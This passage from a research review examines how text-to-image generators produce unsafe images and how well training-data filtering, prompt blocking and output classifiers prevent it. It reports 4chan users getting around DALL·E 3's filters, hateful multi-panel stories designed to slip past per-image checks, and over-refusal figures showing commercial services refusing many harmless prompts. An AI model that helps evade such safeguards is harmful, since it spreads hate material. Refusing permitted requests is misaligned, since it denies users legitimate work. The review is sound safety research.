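The forecast soon came true, though in a different way. On 3 October 2023, a month and a half after the final version of the paper and before its presentation, Microsoft gave all users of its Bing Image Creator free access to DALL·E 3, a new OpenAI model. Within days, 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images* reported that 4chan users were coordinating a campaign to make racist pictures with the tool, add captions and post them on Telegram, Twitter and Instagram.

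*The Folly of DALL-E* (2023), by the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, documented photorealistic antisemitic caricatures from the same campaign. Microsoft's service refused some prompts and blocked some finished images, but users got around both checks and shared advice on how to do so. Microsoft told Bellingcat that it was putting "guardrails and filters" in place, and OpenAI said that Microsoft ran its own safety measures for DALL·E 3.

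Nobody in this campaign needed to download or retrain a model, so the assumption that an attacker has full access was too narrow. In Bellingcat's informal comparison, the hosted model also followed complicated requests better than Stable Diffusion and two other competitors, and it drew more explicit Nazi symbols.

The argument about selection held up better. Media Matters, an American group that monitors right-wing media, later found 4chan threads with instructions for users to save the images they liked, edit them and share them elsewhere. Qu and colleagues had described the same process, in which a model generates images and a person chooses among them.

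The size of the campaign is harder to estimate. Bellingcat counted 254 posts on the politics board that linked to Image Creator in the first days of October, a small number for a board that had received over 120,000 posts a day in Zannettou's data. But one link can start a long thread, and Media Matters found hundreds of posts with the link that drew more than 100,000 replies in total, many with what looked like an AI-generated image. Neither group counted the hateful images or measured how many people saw them outside 4chan.

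### Hateful stories told over several images

Newer image generators can keep the same characters and scenery over a whole conversation, so they can be used to make comics, including hateful ones. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, August 2026), which Qu co-authored, studies this problem. It includes an example from a 1936 Nazi picture book. In one picture, a prosperous couple consult a thin Jewish lawyer, and in a later one the couple are poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Each scene is fairly ordinary, and the antisemitic claim comes from putting them together.

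The researchers collected 4,151 recent posts from 4chan's politics board and found 55 usable hateful stories. They adapted each story into two to five panels, in English and Chinese and in three visual styles. They ran every version three times on each of five Gemini and GPT Image models, for a total of 4,950 runs. Human experts then judged whether the finished sequence conveyed the hateful message.

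| Model | Stories with every panel generated (of 990) | Hateful, among these | Hateful, among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Image | 968 | 80.4% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3 Image | 935 | 97.9% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Image | 945 | 98.6% | 94.1% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 940 | 82.9% | 78.7% |
| GPT Image 2 | 929 | 99.0% | 92.9% |

*The last column follows from the other two.*

The published rates, over 80% for every model and 99.0% for GPT Image 2, leave out the runs in which a model refused or failed to draw a panel. Counting those runs lowers the rates by a few points, and Gemini 3.1 Image then has the highest rate. Gemini 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 had the two lowest rates because they often garbled Chinese lettering, which obscured the point of the story. They did as badly as the others in English, so their lower rates aren't a sign of better safeguards.

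These rates aren't comparable with DreamBooth's 24%. The researchers wrote the stories carefully so that no single panel would look hateful, and the models only had to draw ordinary scenes, which they do well. The results therefore describe what a patient and fairly skilled user can get from these services.

Leng's team also tested detectors on 969 of the hateful stories and 990 harmless ones with similar characters and settings. The best dedicated image-safety model, Q16, caught 34.9% of the hateful stories, and another, LlavaGuard, caught none. A general-purpose Gemini model caught 67.5% when given all the panels together.

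The same Gemini model did much better as a monitor that reads all of a user's requests so far before each new image. In sessions that used only written prompts, it caught 97.3% of the hateful stories, or 107 of 110, and wrongly stopped 2 of 110 harmless ones. When the user supplied the first picture, it caught 92.6%. Part of this advantage may come from reading the requests, which the image-safety models aren't given. A social network that receives only the finished pictures can't read the requests either, and the best method the researchers found for that situation caught 80.2%.

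## Which safeguards were tested, and do they work?

Qu and colleagues proposed three safeguards. Developers could remove unsafe images from the training data, online services could block harmful prompts, and a classifier could check each finished image. The researchers measured the effect of only the last two. They estimated how many unsafe images were in the four models' training data, but they didn't train a model on cleaner data to see whether it produced fewer unsafe images.

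### Is the training data the "root cause"?

The researchers ran their classifier on 700,000 random images from each model's training data. The table lists the share it flagged next to each model's unsafe rate from the main measurement.

| Model | Political | Disturbing | Sexually explicit | Violent | Hateful | Any category | Unsafe images generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 3.99% | 0.45% | 0.48% | 0.33% | 0.09% | 5.29% | 18.92% |
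| Latent Diffusion | 3.65% | 1.22% | 0.59% | 0.32% | 0.13% | 5.80% | 15.53% |
| DALL·E 2 replica | 3.58% | 1.01% | 0.67% | 0.38% | 0.15% | 5.66% | 7.16% |
| DALL·E mini | 2.07% | 1.01% | 0.10% | 0.27% | 0.06% | 3.46% | 16.64% |

Qu and colleagues call these training images the "root cause" of unsafe generation. But three quarters of the images flagged in Stable Diffusion's data were political, and Qu and colleagues later found in *UnsafeBench* that, among real photographs, the classifier does worst on political ones. Without the political images, the flagged share for Stable Diffusion is only about 1.3%.

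False alarms could also explain much of the total. At the 4.4% false-alarm rate from the classifier's own test, only about 1% of Stable Diffusion's data would be unsafe. The false-alarm rate on these photographs is probably lower, since the classifier flagged only 3.46% of DALL·E mini's training images in all, and only 0.5% of the images generated from harmless captions. At a rate of 0.5%, about 6% of Stable Diffusion's data would be unsafe. Both estimates assume that the classifier catches 78% of unsafe images, as it did in its test, and it may well catch fewer in real photographs. The scan therefore gives only a rough idea of the scale.

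If the amount of unsafe training data determined how unsafe a model was, ranking the models by either measure would give the same order. Unsafe Diffusion compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (the rankings disagree on every pair of models) to 1 (they agree on every pair). The rankings agreed on two of the six pairs, which gives −0.33. For hateful images, the order was exactly reversed. DALL·E mini, for example, had the fewest in its training data and generated the most.

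Four models are too few to conclude much from this. Two random rankings of four models would give a coefficient at least this far from zero 75% of the time. Qu and colleagues accept that the training data can't explain the differences between their models, but still call it the root cause. Both could be true if a model must be trained on some unsafe images before it can generate them, and other factors determine how often it does. Testing this requires models that differ only in their training data.

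### A controlled experiment

In *No Safe Dose*, published in May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model repeatedly, changing only the training images. Their collection held 7.94 million images, all made by other image generators, and the safety classifier LlavaGuard labelled 1.2% of them unsafe. They removed all the flagged images for one version, and for two others they duplicated them until they made up 5% and 9.6% of the total. Each trained model produced 10,000 images, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts covering nine kinds of unsafe content.

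| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Adversarial prompts | Safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Unsafe training images made the model less safe, but only under adversarial prompts. The pattern held with three other safety classifiers. The researchers also repeated the 0% and 1.2% runs with different random seeds. The 0% model's results ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, but its worst result was still slightly better than the 1.2% model's best.

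The curve flattens as the unsafe share of the training data rises, which may explain why the 2023 study found no positive correlation. Its training sets ranged only from 3.46% to 5.80% unsafe. On the curve that Friedrich's team fitted, a difference of that size changes the unsafe output by about one percentage point, while the four models in the 2023 study differed by nearly 12 points. Differences in model design could easily hide such a small effect. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different classifiers.

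The rate of unsafe output depended on the proportion of unsafe images in the training data, not their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of one million instead of eight million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. When they kept the proportion at 1.2% and shrank the collection to one million, unsafe output hardly changed (21.5%). Longer training on the same mixture also made little difference. A developer with a huge dataset can therefore get most of the benefit of filtering without finding every unsafe image, and filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

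Models trained on filtered images still produced many unsafe images. LlavaGuard might have missed many unsafe training images, so Friedrich and colleagues built a stricter collection that kept an image only if all four classifiers labeled it safe. This removed another 14.7% of the images, but 13.6% of the resulting model's output was still unsafe, down from 16.6%. That drop is uncertain because changing the random seed can move the result by more than three points. A model trained on 1.5 million real web images that had passed LlavaGuard's check had a higher rate of unsafe output, 23.1%.

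Removing every flagged image from the original training collection cut the share of unsafe outputs under adversarial prompts from 22.8% to 18.3%, or by about a fifth. The researchers suggest that a model can combine things it learned from safe images into an unsafe one. That seems plausible, since a model that can draw people, knives and red liquid can already draw most of a violent scene. "Root cause" is therefore too strong a term for the unsafe images in the training data.

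Filtering training data looks least useful against hateful images. The rates of sexual content and nudity in the output closely followed the amount of flagged images in the training data, but the rate of hateful images showed no significant link to it. Hateful images made up 0.57% of output from the model trained on no flagged images, 0.45% from the model trained on the original mixture and 1.21% from the model trained on the most flagged images. Friedrich's team suggest that generating nudity depends on having learned what it looks like, whereas whether an image is hateful often depends on context. Hateful images were also rare in every model's output, which makes a modest effect hard to detect.

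Changing the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, helped more. The researchers replaced the default with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to suppress unsafe concepts. Combined with filtered data, it lowered the share of unsafe images from 16.6% to 9.6%. Ordinary CLIP gave 14.7%, so about five of the seven percentage points came from the safety retraining. Even with unfiltered data, the SafeCLIP model produced 13.0% unsafe images, less than the default model did with filtered data.

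Later training can undo part of these gains. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 attractive images, all of which the four classifiers had labelled safe. The unsafe output of the 0% model rose by 8.7 points to 25.3%, and that of the 1.2% model rose to 26.6%. This reduced the benefit of cleaning the original collection from about four points to 1.3. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the models better at drawing in general, including unsafe things.

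Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model to restore what a developer removed. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, found that removing images of children from training data gave limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones. Similarly, in the meme experiment in *Unsafe Diffusion*, brief retraining enabled Stable Diffusion to draw a caricature it couldn't draw from the name alone.

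Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators and provided some of the computing resources. The main result, that careless data collection has bad consequences, doesn't obviously make developers look good. The team also cautions that rising unsafe rates need not reflect weaker safeguards, which is more convenient for a developer. They have released the models, images and safety labels to other researchers, who can check the work.

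### Blocking prompts

An online service can refuse a prompt before generating anything. Qu and colleagues tested a simple version of this by dropping every prompt that contained any of 66 forbidden keywords. The share of unsafe images fell from 14.56% for all prompts to 9.34% for the remaining ones, a reduction of about 36%.

The test favoured the filter because the researchers had used the filter's 66 keywords to collect the Lexica prompts, whereas real users don't choose their words from that list. Removing all the Lexica prompts alone would have lowered the rate to about 9.4%. The filter may not have removed exactly those prompts, since Lexica's search returns similar images whether or not their prompts contain the search term. The 4chan sentences would have made a fairer test because they were collected without the keywords, but the researchers give no separate result for them.

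*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger reduction on the same version of Stable Diffusion. The researchers used 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, including copyright and illegal activity, and counted a prompt as successful if at least one of two images showed the intended content. Their keyword filter cut the average success rate from 79.0% to 11.9%. However, existing word lists missed too much, so they had written a new one to suit their benchmark, which gave this filter a similar advantage.

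The result for a ready-made text classifier is probably a better guide to what a service could expect. The classifier cut the success rate to about 25%, based on the figures for the individual categories. (The published average of 17.0% doesn't match those figures.) It worked well on sexual prompts and poorly on copyright, which it wasn't designed to detect.

These reductions mean little unless we also know how the safeguards affect harmless requests, because a filter that blocked every prompt would prevent every unsafe image. Qu and colleagues don't report how many harmless prompts their list blocked. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how often commercial services refuse harmless requests. They used a language model to write 1,800 harmless prompts that sound sensitive, along with harmful counterparts for nearly all of them.

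| Model or service | Refused harmless prompts | Refused harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| DALL·E 3, through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with output filter | 2.0% | 3.0% |

FLUX1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3 both refused one of the harmless requests, which asked for a tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. The refusal rates would be much lower in ordinary use, because Cheng and colleagues kept only the prompts that another model tended to refuse. The rates also include refusals from every check a service makes, including checks on the finished image.

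In general, the services that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones. But DALL·E 3's developer interface refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a text filter based on a language model. Unlike a list of keywords, such a filter can take context into account.

These safeguards don't constrain someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that prompt blocking can't protect models like Stable Diffusion, and they call for more sophisticated techniques. The same limitation applies to the other three models they tested. Zhang and colleagues tried nine methods that steer the generation process or alter the model. Most were poor at suppressing several kinds of content at once, and stronger protection usually made the images worse.

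### Checking the finished image

The third safeguard is a classifier that checks the image before the user sees it. The 2023 classifier caught 78% of unsafe images in its original test, but only 44.19% of the successful hateful memes that the researchers had made by editing pictures.

The two decimal places make this figure look more precise than it is. The judges counted only 43 successful memes, so the classifier must have flagged 19 of them. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 59%.

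Some of the 24 misses may be defensible, because 16 of the 43 memes showed Pepe the Frog, who isn't always a hateful figure. The other 27 showed the Happy Merchant, an openly antisemitic caricature. The classifier flagged only 19 memes in total, so it missed at least eight of these. It may also have flagged some memes for the wrong reason, since a meme about a politician could have triggered the detector for political images.

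Qu and colleagues suggest adding hateful memes to the classifier's training data. This would probably help the classifier detect well-known memes, since its training data included only about 21 hateful images. It would help less with new memes.

The results from Zhang and colleagues also suggest that an image filter works best on the content it was built for. A filter for sexual images cut the success rate of explicit prompts from 97.6% to 17.2%, but it barely affected most other categories. Q16 greatly reduced the rate for violent and disturbing images but only slightly reduced it for sexual images. All the prompt and image filters together brought the average success rate down to 8.9%, though much of that reduction came from the custom word list.

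Someone who runs the model at home can switch off an output filter, but a social network can still run its own classifier on the images people upload, regardless of which model made them. Classifying uploads is the only one of the three safeguards that still works after someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model has downloaded it.

### Images that are harmful in use

All these filters look for objectionable content. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) covers images that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as a forged record, a fake login page, or a cheerful cartoon poster with dangerous advice about medicines. Qu's team would have labelled most of these images safe, because nothing in them is sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful or political. The problem was also less pressing in 2022 because image generators could rarely produce readable text.

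Zhu and colleagues gave 669 requests for such images to 11 current generators. The generators refused 2.45% of them on average, ranging from 0.45% for Wan 2.7 Image to 5.38% for GPT Image 2. Three AI models rated how fully each image carried out the harmful request on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.46. Human ratings of a sample closely matched the models' ratings. The ratings measure how usable an image appears, and the researchers didn't test whether the images would deceive or hurt anyone.

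The low refusal rate doesn't mean that safeguards have got worse since 2023, or that these generators would draw pornography just as readily. In the *OVERT* tests, the four commercial services refused nearly all the harmful sexual prompts but far fewer of those involving privacy or copyright. Developers seem to have concentrated on blocking images that look harmful, rather than images such as forged documents, whose harm isn't visible.

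Dedicated safety detectors have the same gap. Zhu and colleagues ran five of them on 500 images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful, and they caught between 1.6% and 44%. LlavaGuard, the main classifier in *No Safe Dose*, caught the fewest. Llama Guard 4 improved from 14.6% to 43% when it also received the prompt, which fits the earlier finding that hateful picture stories are easier to catch from a user's requests.

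A general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, caught 62.6% of the images when the researchers gave it a broad safety policy. When they had it check separately for each way an image can serve a harmful purpose, it caught 90.8% and raised no false alarms on 200 harmless images. These checks followed the same five categories the researchers had used to write the requests, so the method may work less well on harmful uses they didn't think of.
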